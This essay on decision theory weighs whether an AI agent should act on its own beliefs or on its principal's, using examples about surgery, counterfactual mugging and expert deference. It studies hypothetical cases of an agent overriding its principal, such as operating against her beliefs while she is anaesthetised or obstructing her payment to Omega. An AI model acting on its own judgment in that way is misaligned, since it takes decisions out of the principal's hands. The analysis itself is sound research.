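Two parties with different priors can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree. Suppose that before the scan the principal put the odds of success at 12 to 1 (a probability of about 0.92) and the agent put them at 2 to 1 (about 0.67). Both would have operated. They then see the same shadow, and this time both accept that it is three times as likely when an operation would fail as when it would succeed. Each divides the odds by three, which gives the principal 4 to 1 (0.8) and the agent 2 to 3 (0.4). She still wants the operation, although she has seen everything the agent has seen and made no mistake.

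A second, independent finding of the same strength would take her to 4 to 3, or 0.57, and she would decline too. Agreeing through discussion alone may take much longer. Nayebi proves that parties without a common prior can still come to agree, but his upper bound on the number of messages grows with the number of possible states, and twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million states. The bound is for a general procedure, so many real disagreements should end sooner.

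Demski describes a case in which the agent and the humans have very different priors. Given all the evidence so far, the agent's beliefs imply that a plan will very probably have many good consequences, while the humans think it will very probably have many bad ones. The agent has to decide now whether to go ahead, so there is no time to test the hypotheses behind the disagreement.

Suppose a surgical system finds a growth while the principal is under anaesthetic. The system gives removal a 0.9 chance of going well, but she would have given it 0.3 on the same findings. Her utilities are 100 for a successful removal, 0 for a failed one and 60 for leaving the growth alone. A value-learning agent removes the growth, because the expected utility of removal is 90 by its own probability. A policy-alignment agent leaves it, because the expected utility of removal is only 30 by hers. Removal is 30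 better than leaving the growth by the system's probability and 30 worse by the principal's.

Demski himself questioned whether this case would ever arise. People want to be involved in big decisions about their future, so a value-learning agent that understood this would set up safeguards in advance. This objection has force when the principal is awake and the agent can ask her beforehand, but it depends on how much she values being consulted compared with what the agent thinks is at stake.

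*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a robot unsure of a fully rational person's utilities does best to leave the decision to her, but concedes that this guarantee breaks down when the two hold different beliefs about the world. The earlier agent did not know whether she valued declining at 60 or at 30, and expected 45 from declining without asking and 50 from asking first. If she shared its probability of 0.4, letting her choose would also be worth 50. But she believes the probability is 0.8 and would operate whichever value she held, which the agent values at only 40. The agent still has a reason to ask her how much she values declining, but not to let her decide.

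### Calculations the principal has not done

An agent may also disagree with her because it has done a calculation that she hasn't, even when both have the same evidence. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studied two parties who share a prior but cannot compute everything that follows from it. If their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about any question only if they also disagree about the size of someone's average error. That average does not depend on the state of the world, so Hanson concludes that such disagreements are not fundamentally about information.

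Most of the time, an agent's better calculation causes no more trouble than its better evidence. Suppose the agent can bet the principal's money, at even odds, on whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even. The principal doesn't know, so she gives it a probability of 0.5. She would still approve of the policy "work it out and bet on the answer", so both designs place the winning bet. The designs choose differently when what happens in one case depends on what the agent would have done in the other.

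The standard example is a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that is always honest and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega tells you that the coin landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, since the coin has already landed. But before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

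In this case, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay. An agent following updateless decision theory pays, because it chooses a whole policy using the beliefs it had before its observations.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it were odd, would pay $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 in the even case. Demski supposes that the agent has the first million digits in memory from the start, while the principal knows no more than a hundred. He makes both designs updateless, so that the only difference between them is whose beliefs they use. If we count her utility in dollars, the options look like this:

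| Design | Probability that the digit is even | Pay | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | 1 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Policy alignment | 0.5 | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |

If Omega approaches the principal instead, the value-learning agent may even try to stop her from paying.

The principal wants her agent to pay even when it knows the digit is even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) explains why by imagining that she writes the agent and must decide whether it will pay when asked. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which anyone who thinks the two are equally likely should take. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) argues that an agent that can't compute the digit should pay, while one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. Yet if the first agent were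 asked to write the second, it would write one that pays.

Demski admits that the case will not persuade anyone who thinks one should refuse to pay in the coin version. Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* questioned whether the pi version is well defined, because Omega has to work out what an agent would do after verifying that an odd digit is even. The commitment can also become expensive. In Demski's later *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega returns a week later and asks for payment again because of the same toss. The odds are still even under the original beliefs, so the reasoning that favoured paying the first time still applies.

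For people who would refuse to pay, Demski offered another example. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the agent will take only half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the agent will take all of it. The agent has a proof of what Omega does, so it treats the sum as settled, takes everything and gets $10. The principal, who has no such proof, would expect $500 from an agent that takes half. A reader blamed the agent's decision theory, arguing that a value-learning agent could also get the $500 if it reasoned well about Omega's prediction and did not treat the proof as a given. Demski agreed that this is possible, but thought it hard to remove the right knowledge from an agent's prior without removing too much.

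An updateless agent can also go wrong if its prior contains too little knowledge. Demski imagines one whose prior contains nothing specific about our world. Beings in another world that this prior rates as more probable than ours could offer to serve the principal's utilities there if the agent serves theirs everywhere else, including on Earth. A value-learning agent might accept this bargain, but a policy-alignment agent would accept only if the principal approved. These examples all require extraordinary predictors or bargains across worlds. The example of the growth found during surgery is a better guide to what could go wrong in practice because it requires only two different priors and a shortage of time.

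### Estimating what she believes

A policy-alignment agent cannot observe the principal's p and u directly, so it has to estimate them using its own beliefs. Demski considers this less dangerous than using those beliefs to judge the plan itself. If the agent is sure a plan is good but knows the principal would strongly disagree, it will not carry out the plan, so the design fails only if the agent misjudges her p or u.

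Such an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of her threshold. Suppose her probability is 0.8. If the agent estimates it at 0.65, it will still operate, and nobody will notice the mistake. If the agent estimates it at 0.55, it will decline, which by her own beliefs lowers her expected utility by 20.

From the outside, that refusal looks the same as several others. A value-learning agent that puts the chance of success at 0.4 also declines, and it is working as designed. An agent that has her beliefs right but wrongly thinks she values declining at 85 declines too. To tell these cases apart, someone would need to compare the figures the system used with her own, which are a 0.8 chance of success and a value of 60 for declining. Because she can report her beliefs, an error about them is easier to find than an error in the agent's medical forecast, which may show up only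 after many operations.

Sometimes the principal has no opinion about what the agent should do, because the agent's epistemic state may include a huge stream of data, parts of which no human could understand. Demski suggests that the agent could choose among short descriptions of policies that she could understand, but does not find this entirely satisfactory. Her beliefs may also be inconsistent, and the agent then has to decide which are really hers and which are mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and asks whether an AI system should help him do it. If the agent dismissed every belief it thought false, it would be using its own beliefs again instead of the principal's.

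One reader of Demski's post suggests using both estimates. The agent would follow the combined rule, but ask the principal first whenever its choice departed too far from what she would approve. If its own probability were 0.4 and it estimated hers at 0.8, the two would fall on opposite sides of the 0.6 threshold, so it would ask before declining. If it wrongly estimated hers at 0.55, it would see no disagreement and decline without asking.

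## When a principal would choose to rely on the agent's probabilities

A principal who still believes 0.8 after hearing the agent's 0.4 is not treating the agent as much of an expert, since most people who consult an expert are prepared to change their minds. If she would adopt the 0.4, she would also want to decline the operation, which is what the combined rule would do. She can also ask whether she would hand over the decision before knowing what the agent will report.

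### Choosing before the agent reports

In the scan example, the principal expected 84 from letting the agent act on what it found and 80 from operating regardless. Suppose instead that the agent will give her only a probability. She expects it to report 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 0.4 with probability 0.2, and would adopt either figure as her own. Her expected values for delegating and for operating regardless are still 84 and 80.

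Her whole gain comes from the low report, since she would have operated anyway after the high one. The low report occurs in 20% of cases, and she then gets 60 instead of an operation she would value at 40, so her expected gain is 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If she thinks the reports carry no information, the chance is still 0.8 after a report of 0.4, and declining leaves her 20 worse off instead of 20 better off. Delegating is then worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76. But delegating can be worthwhile even if she doesn't believe the agent completely. If a report of 0.4 would lower her own probability only to 0.55, delegating is worth 81. Her choice here depends on whether the low report would take her probability below her threshold of 0.6.

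She could also ask for the report and then decide for herself.

| What she does | Value if she would adopt the reports | Value if the reports carry no information |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 80 | 80 |
| Delegate | 84 | 76 |
| Hear the report, then decide | 84 | 80 |

The last row illustrates a result I. J. Good published in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates on it correctly and then chooses the best act. Under these conditions, hearing the report is at least as good for the principal as either alternative. Delegation makes sense when she cannot hear the report (for example, under anaesthetic), has too many decisions to make herself, or would interpret the report badly. All of this assumes that the agent reports what it believes.

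### Reflection and experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers call the readiness to adopt whatever the expert reports *Reflection*. If p is the principal's probabilities, q is the expert's, and r is any particular set of probabilities that the expert might hold, she satisfies Reflection when

p( · | q = r) = r

A principal defers to the expert if, given that the expert's probabilities are r, hers are r too. She would then approve of every choice the combined rule made once she heard the expert's probabilities.

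Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert *modest* if it doubts its own expertise. Suppose a hospital has two AI systems, A and B, and the principal wants to defer to whichever has the better judgement, but doesn't know which that is. A gives a probability of 0.7 to being the better system, and B gives itself 0.6. If she learns that the better system's probabilities are A's, she can be certain that A is the better system. But Reflection requires her to adopt A's probabilities, including its probability of only 0.7 that A is better. She cannot do both, so nobody with coherent beliefs can satisfy Reflection towards an expert that might be modest. Yet it seems sensible to defer to an expert who admits some doubt.

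Under *New Reflection*, a popular repair, she adopts the probabilities the expert would hold if it learned that it was the expert. Learning this would move A from 0.7 to 1, which removes the contradiction.

But New Reflection is too weak a condition. Suppose instead that each system gives a probability of 0.8 to the *other* one being better, while the principal gives each a probability of 0.5. New Reflection still holds, because either system would become certain that it was better if it learned that it was. Suppose the principal can bet on which system is better, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she lets the better system choose for her, it always bets on the other system, so she loses 1 for certain. If she chooses herself, her expected payoff is 0. Dorst and colleagues call an expert like this an *anti-expert*, and a theory on which she counts as deferring to it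 is clearly wrong.

Herrmann and colleagues give a two-state example with the opposite pattern. In the two-system case, A would be 0.8 confident that it was the better one, B would be 0.9 confident that it was, and the principal is again undecided. The better system now always bets on itself, so the principal is certain to win 1 if she delegates the same bet. She should obviously delegate, even though she cannot satisfy Reflection because both systems are modest.

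### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference by decisions. Someone defers to an expert if, for every decision she might face, she would at least as soon have the expert's probabilities make it, with her utilities, as choose any of the options herself. They then prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on her beliefs called *total trust*:

E_p[X | E_q(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

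Here E_p is the principal's expectation and E_q is the expert's. If she learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, she must expect at least t too. For example, if she learns only that the expert expects a utility of 60 or more from operating, she must also expect 60 or more. Applying the same condition to the negative of the quantity covers estimates that are *at most* t.

Total trust can hold for modest experts because of the words "at least". In the first example with the two systems, the principal becomes certain that A is better when she learns that the better system gives A a probability of at least 0.7. Total trust permits this because certainty is more than 0.7, whereas Reflection would have required her probability to be exactly 0.7.

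A principal without total trust in the agent should sometimes refuse to delegate. Suppose that whenever the agent's estimate of the operation's utility is 70 or more, she would expect only 50, and that the agent's other possible estimates are all below 60. She can decline the operation for a certain 60. If she delegates, the agent will choose the operation exactly when its estimate is at least 70, so she expects 50 in those cases and gets 60 in the rest. She does better by always declining. Any failure of total trust leaves a similar gap between the agent's estimate and hers, and delegating is a bad choice when the value of a sure alternative lies in that gap.

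The other half of the proof is simple when there are only two options. The agent chooses the operation when it expects the operation to be at least as good as declining, and total trust means that the principal would then expect the same.

With more options, suppose the principal totally trusts the agent but still expects some option to do better than delegating. At least one of the opinions the agent might hold must then also favour some option over delegating, because otherwise total trust would make her agree that none is better. Only a modest agent could hold such an opinion, since an agent sure of its own probabilities would know that delegating yields its own favourite. Among all the possible opinions and options, some pair gives the largest expected advantage over delegating. That option must be the agent's favourite under that opinion, because an option it liked better would have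 an even larger advantage. So whenever the agent estimates the option's advantage to be this large, delegating produces that option and the actual advantage is zero. But total trust requires the principal to expect an advantage in those cases at least as large as the estimate, which is a contradiction.

A principal can trust the expert's probability for every event, including conditional probabilities, and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide. Dorst had conjectured in earlier work that such trust would be enough for her to rely on the expert, but a computer search found a counterexample. It has three possible states and a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which is true. The principal gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects the gamble to lose 0.26. The expert would always accept it, because every opinion the expert might hold gives it an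 expected gain of between 0.3 and 6.9. Her estimate of the gamble is therefore below any the expert could have, even though she trusts the expert about every event.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own under every proper scoring rule, including rules that score estimates of quantities. A better score on one such rule is not enough, so a patient cannot conclude from a better Brier score alone that total trust is warranted.

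This medical case adapts an example from Dorst and colleagues. A patient thinks her operation has a 0.4 chance of success, and that a system is equally likely to report 0.9 or 0.4. She thinks the operation would succeed 80% of the time after a report of 0.9 and never after a report of 0.4. She expects the system to have a Brier score of 0.165, which is better than the 0.24 she expects for herself, since lower scores are better. Suppose she values success at 100 and failure at 0. If declining is worth 60 to her, she should delegate, which is worth 70. But if declining is worth 85, delegating is worth only 82.5, because the system would choose the operation after reporting 0.9, when she thinks the chance of success is only 0.8.

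### Trust on some questions only

Dorst and colleagues point out that we rely on weather forecasters for tomorrow's weather but not for whether to throw out old bananas. *Local trust* is total trust restricted to quantities that depend only on the answer to a particular question, such as whether the operation will succeed.

Local trust can hold without Reflection even when the agent has no doubts about itself. Suppose an agent will report a chance of 1, 0.6 or 0, and a patient gives these reports probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. She would adopt a report of 1 or 0, but would put the chance at only 0.5 after a report of 0.6, which violates Reflection. If she learns only that the report is at least 0.6, her probability is two-thirds, and if she learns only that it is at most 0.6, her probability is one-third. The first is above 0.6 and the second is below it, so she trusts the agent on this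 question.

Suppose declining is worth 55 to her. Without the agent, she would decline. If she delegates, the agent operates after reports of 1 and 0.6, which gives her an expected utility of 0.25 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 55 = 63.75. If she hears the report and decides for herself, she operates only after a report of 1, for an expected utility of 66.25. She does better with the agent's probabilities than with her own, and better still if she corrects them for what she knows about the agent.

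When a principal chooses between two acts whose results depend only on that question, local trust guarantees that delegating is at least as good as choosing either act. For larger sets of options, Dorst and colleagues had proved only that preferring to delegate every such decision implies local trust, and had conjectured the converse.

### Agents whose values differ

A system that follows the combined rule is supposed to use the principal's utilities, but it may have them slightly wrong, and some systems have aims of their own. Herrmann and colleagues extended the theorem to agents whose utilities differ from the principal's. They assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that any two available acts can be combined into one that follows the first in some states and the second in the rest. Under these assumptions, the principal prefers to delegate every decision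 only if she would share the agent's preferences after learning its beliefs and utilities, meaning that whenever she would strictly prefer one act to another, the agent does too.

Suppose this fails, so that on learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, the principal would prefer act *a* while the agent prefers act *b*. She could then face a choice between two options that have the same result unless the agent has exactly those beliefs and utilities, in which case one leads to *a* and the other to *b*. The agent would choose the option leading to *b*, so she would do better to choose for herself. The theorem also implies that if the agent considers one event more likely than another, she must consider it at least as likely once she knows the agent's beliefs and utilities. Nearly complete agreement is a lot to ask, so Herrmann and colleagues think people should hesitate to hand every decision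 to an AI system, even a very capable one.

Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less agreement about values. In the running example, suppose the agent uses its own value for declining. If that value is between 40 and 90, the agent operates after a report of 0.9 and declines after a report of 0.4, as the principal would want, so delegating is still worth 84 to her. If the value is 95, the agent always declines, and delegating is worth only 60.

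An agent's beliefs can also differ from the principal's without harming her. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and an underconfident agent that gives it 0.6 when rain is certain and 0.4 when it is impossible. Someone will offer a bet that returns 1 if it rains, at an unknown price. At a price of 0.9, the agent refuses even when its 0.6 would convince her that rain is certain. She would disagree with that refusal, but without the agent she would refuse too. At a price of 0.5, the agent bets only when it will rain. At any price, delegating leaves her no worse off than deciding alone.

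Whether better information makes up for different values depends on the numbers. In another of their examples, Alice must decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she would open it. Bob knows one of the two values that are *not* in the box. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would be worth 2.33. But his own payoff from opening the box is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, and he knows which. He therefore sometimes opens a box she would want left shut, and sometimes leaves shut one she would want opened. Letting him decide is then worth only 1.92, less than the 2 she gets by deciding herself, because she loses 0.42 from his different values and gains only 0.33 from his information.

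An agent may also have greater *reach*, meaning access to decisions the principal could never face herself. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice is equally likely to face any of three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She opens a box only if its average isn't negative, so she can expect 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also get two boxes with averages of 2.5 and 5, so he can expect 1.9 from a box drawn at random from all five. Alice would gain from delegating to Bob even if he kept a fee, as long as it was less than 1.23 per box.

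An agent's greater reach can also harm the principal. An AI system can manipulate people in ways a human could not, or get its principal into fast, high-stakes automated negotiations. If the extra boxes had been bad and Bob had been unable to refuse them, delegating could have been worse than deciding alone, however good his judgement. A principal can learn how an agent performs by trying it on small, repeated decisions, but that is little help with a single large one.

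### How people decide whether to rely on AI

These theorems concern what a principal should prefer given her beliefs about the agent, and those beliefs may be wrong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied how people form such beliefs. They had 240 adults in the United States check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task. The supposed AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also stated how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves. Good performance earned a bonus.

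Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, with each additional 10 percentage points multiplying the odds of delegating by about 1.2. At that rate, someone who delegated half the time when she thought the AI was 30% accurate would delegate about three-quarters of the time if she thought it was 90% accurate. An expected-utility maximiser would instead switch from never delegating to always delegating as soon as her estimate for the AI passed her estimate for herself. Self-confidence reduced delegation nearly as strongly, after controlling for beliefs about the AI.

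Participants' beliefs also changed slowly, moving in the right direction after each answer but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. A principal who learns this slowly would underuse a good agent and overuse a bad one for longer than the evidence justified.

Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. People may carry trust from one subject to another, which would be a mistake when accuracy differs so much between subjects. But the effect disappeared when the researchers compared each participant's ratings only with that person's other ratings, so it may partly reflect that some people trust AI more than others do.

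Other studies differ on whether people rely on AI too much or too little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working on questions where a model had low confidence adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of cooperative question answering, teams more often relied on AI too little. They failed to adopt correct AI answers in 3.9% of the cases where these would have helped, and gave up their own correct answers for wrong ones in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. The second rate rose above 10% when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

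Incentives also affect how much people rely on advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice that was usually wrong made people much more confident and much less accurate. When participants were paid for accuracy, they asked for the advice less and did better.

These studies score reliance by whether each piece of advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, likewise defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This method works for questions with a known answer, but it is too strict for forecasts, since a good decision can still turn out badly.

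### Adopting the AI's opinion or weighing it

Philosophers disagree about how someone should use an authority's opinion. *Preemptionists*, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that it should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the idea to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. The main argument for preemption is that if a system is right more often than its user, she can expect to do worse whenever she departs from its answer for her own reasons.

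Lange rejects preemptionism in favour of a *total evidence* view, on which the user treats the AI's output as one strong reason among her others. The user may have evidence that a reliable system lacks, and because the system's reasoning is hidden and its record is good, she may wrongly assume that its output already reflects that evidence. If she drops her own reasons and the system provides none, she also cannot notice when it goes wrong. Lange would have users defer by default, except when the question is outside the field in which the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system's output plausibly does not reflect.

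Lange is right about a principal who reasons perfectly. The track-record argument shows that adopting the agent's opinion is better than relying on her own, but she can also combine the two. In the example of local trust, combining them was worth 66.25, compared with 63.75 for delegating and 55 for deciding alone. Preemption does just as well only when her own evidence adds nothing to the agent's report.

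The best argument for preemptionism is that people combine opinions badly. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, earlier research found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when averaging would be more accurate. Suppose the principal in the running example ought to adopt the agent's report but moves only a third of the way towards it. A report of 0.4 takes her from 0.8 to 0.67, which is still above her threshold of 0.6, so she has the operation. Hearing the report is then worth no more than deciding alone, and she loses the gain of 4 that delegating would have given her.

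She can avoid this without ignoring what she knows. Suppose she recovered easily from a similar operation years ago, and the agent's records don't go back that far. She could try to judge for herself how much this should raise the agent's 0.4, or, as Lange also suggests, she could tell the agent and ask for a new estimate. If the new estimate is 0.65, the combined rule will choose the operation. The agent will have weighed the medical evidence, which it can probably do better than she can.

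## Separating the principal's utilities from her beliefs

The combined rule needs the principal's utilities without her probabilities mixed in. The running example gives these utilities as 100, 0 and 60. Learning them by watching her choose is harder, because her choices depend on both her utilities and her probabilities, and many pairs of the two lead to the same choices.

### Savage's result

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have solved this problem by inferring beliefs from bets. Suppose the principal can choose between winning $100 if her operation would succeed and winning $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. If she is indifferent between the two bets, she seems to think that success is 80% likely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts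 satisfy six axioms, she acts as if she maximises expected utility with one particular probability function and with utilities that are fixed except for their zero and unit.

The bet reveals her probability only if $100 is worth the same to her whether or not the operation would succeed. Utility is *state-independent* if it depends only on the outcome, and *state-dependent* if it also varies with the state. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Robert Aumann and the economist Jacques Drèze pointed out that Savage's probabilities would no longer be unique without state-independence. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, recounts that Savage admitted to Aumann that this was a serious problem, but was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach.

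### Exchanging probability for utility

Let u(s, x) be the utility of outcome x in state s, and let p be the principal's probabilities. Take any other probabilities p′ that rule out none of the states she considers possible, and rescale her utilities:

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) / p′(s)

Multiplying u′(s, x) by p′(s) gives p(s) × u(s, x) again, so every act keeps its expected utility. In the running example, we can replace her probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.5 if we multiply the utilities by 1.6 in the state where the operation would succeed and by 0.4 in the other state.

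| | If it would succeed | If it would fail | Her expected utility | With the agent's 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Her probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2** | | | | |
| Operating | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Declining | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Her probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5** | | | | |
| Operating | 160 | 0 | 80 | 64 |
| Declining | 96 | 24 | 60 | 52.8 |

Her own values stay at 80 and 60, and the value of every other act is also unchanged, so her choices cannot show which description is right. But the combined rule favors declining under the original description and operating under the rescaled one. It favors operating whenever p′ gives success a probability below 0.64. If p′ equals the agent's probabilities, the combined rule reproduces her own 80 and 60, so the agent's knowledge makes no difference.

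The rescaled utilities would mean that everything matters four times as much to her if the operation would succeed. That could be true. Perhaps the operation would succeed only if her heart is strong, and a strong heart would also give her many more years to live with the result.

Savage's axioms do not exclude this possibility. One of them requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state, and the rescaled utilities satisfy it because multiplying by 1.6 or 0.4 never changes a ranking. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) makes the general point that the rescaled version represents the same preferences, so it must satisfy every axiom about preferences that the original does. State-independence is therefore an extra assumption that no choice can confirm.

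Tsakas gives an example in which assuming that a dollar is worth the same to someone in every outcome leads to a badly wrong estimate of her beliefs. An illness has paralysed a man, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth far more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. An insurer offers to pay $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she would pay at most $10,000 for the policy. Anyone who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to her either way would conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. Her behaviour fits her real belief only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Rewarding her for accurate forecasts would not help, because if her payment depended on the squared error of her forecast, as in the Brier score, she would do best by reporting 90%.

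One natural repair, including the state in the description of the outcome, conflicts with what Savage's theorem requires. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome should be "drinking lemonade in hot weather". The theorem needs preferences among all possible combinations of states and outcomes, including an act that leads to drinking lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Nobody can choose such an act, so the principal can't make the choices that were supposed to reveal her beliefs.

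### Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Richard Jeffrey's own decision theory does not separate states from outcomes. It assigns both probability and desirability to propositions, such as "I have the operation and it succeeds", and treats acts as propositions too. But probabilities are not unique in this theory either. Abram Demski's post *probability is real and value is complex* explains this geometrically and credits Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, and later Vladimir Nesov, with the basic observation.

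Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability V. Let Q = P × V, and draw the proposition as an arrow from the origin to the point (P, Q). If two propositions cannot both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. A proposition's desirability is the slope of its arrow, so the principal's preferences depend only on which arrows are steeper. *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation* turns all the arrows by the same small angle. This changes every probability but keeps the order of the slopes, provided that no arrow crosses the vertical.

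In the running example, suppose the principal thinks she is equally likely to have the operation or decline it. Her average utility is then 70. Let V be an event's utility minus 70. We then multiply the event's probability by 1 − 0.01V and divide V by the same factor. Geometrically, this is a rotation combined with ordinary changes of scale.

| Event | Probability | Utility V | Factor | New probability | New utility |
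|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She operates and it succeeds | 0.40 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 42.9 |
| She operates and it fails | 0.10 | −70 | 1.7 | 0.17 | −41.2 |
| She declines | 0.50 | −10 | 1.1 | 0.55 | −9.1 |

A proposition that had desirability V now has desirability V / (1 − 0.01V), which rises whenever V rises, so she ranks all propositions as before. Operating is now worth 11.1 and declining −9.1. But her probability of success if she operates has fallen from 0.8 to 0.28 / 0.45, or 0.62. If the combined rule used these new utilities with the agent's probability of 0.4, operating would be worth −7.6, above the −9.1 for declining, so the rule would recommend operating.

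Oddly, under the rotated beliefs she gives the operation a 0.62 chance of working if she has it, but if she declines, she thinks there was a 0.8 chance that it would have worked. In Demski's own example, a traveller's choice of path likewise becomes evidence about which of two worlds she is in. A designer who insists that the patient's choice is no evidence about the state of her heart can reject the rotated description on that ground. The earlier rescaling can't be rejected this way, so it is the more serious problem for the combined rule.

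Neither change affects policy alignment, which ranks the agent's possible acts by the principal's own beliefs and utilities together. Both changes preserve her ranking of propositions, including those about what the agent does, and policy alignment uses only that ranking. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski imagines someone devoted to love who ignores all evidence that love isn't real. She may consider it impossible that love isn't real, or she may not care what happens if it isn't. A policy-alignment agent doesn't need to know which, but an agent that follows the combined rule and thinks love probably isn't real does, because it would plan for that case only if she cared about it.

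Demski concludes that it makes little sense to speak of a person's true utility function in isolation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* sets out the opposing view that degrees of belief are real features of a person's mind and help cause her preferences. On this view, two people who always make the same choices can still differ psychologically, because one is 80% confident and the other is 50% confident but cares more about one of the states. This seems right for a patient who can say that she expects the operation to work and explain why. The combined rule then has a definite answer, but we cannot work it out from her choices alone.

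### Beliefs inside the description of an outcome

Even a utility that she states herself can contain a belief. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition A is an average over the more specific ways A₁, A₂ and so on in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) × V(Aᵢ)

The principal's 60 for declining may be such an average. Suppose she values living with a stable condition at 80 and living with a worsening one at 0, and thinks there is a 0.25 chance that it will worsen. Then declining is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60 to her. If the agent puts the chance of worsening at 0.6, declining is worth only 0.4 × 80 = 32 by her values. Operating is worth 40 by the agent's estimate, so the agent should operate. If a designer recorded her 60 as a pure utility, the agent would decline, because it would be using its own probabilities for the operation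 but hers for the illness.

Asking the principal about more specific outcomes fixes this case, but her utility for "a stable condition" is still an average over good and bad years. A designer can't refine every description indefinitely and doesn't have to, because more detail changes the decision only where the agent and the principal have different beliefs about how an outcome will turn out. The agent can therefore compare its forecasts with hers and ask first about the outcomes where they differ most.

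### Learning values from behaviour

Many systems infer what people want from what they do. Economists call their version *dynamic discrete choice*, and machine-learning researchers call theirs *inverse reinforcement learning*. Both assume that people act to maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). The largest application Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

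Even if a designer knows a person's beliefs and she chooses well, her behaviour does not reveal a unique reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that her behaviour leaves open a "potential", an amount that depends on the situation she is in. For example, she might gain a bonus on entering a situation and give it back on leaving. If the two cancel on average under the beliefs the designer attributed to her, she acts as if neither existed. If an agent combines the inferred reward with its own beliefs, they may no longer cancel, and the agent may choose an act that her real values would not support.

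Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person who may choose badly by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her reasoning and biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. For example, a patient who has an operation may want to get well and choose sensibly, want to stay ill and always choose whatever serves her wishes worst, or want nothing and have the operation out of habit. If an agent cannot rule any of these out, then whatever it does, there is some reward function by which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible choice would.

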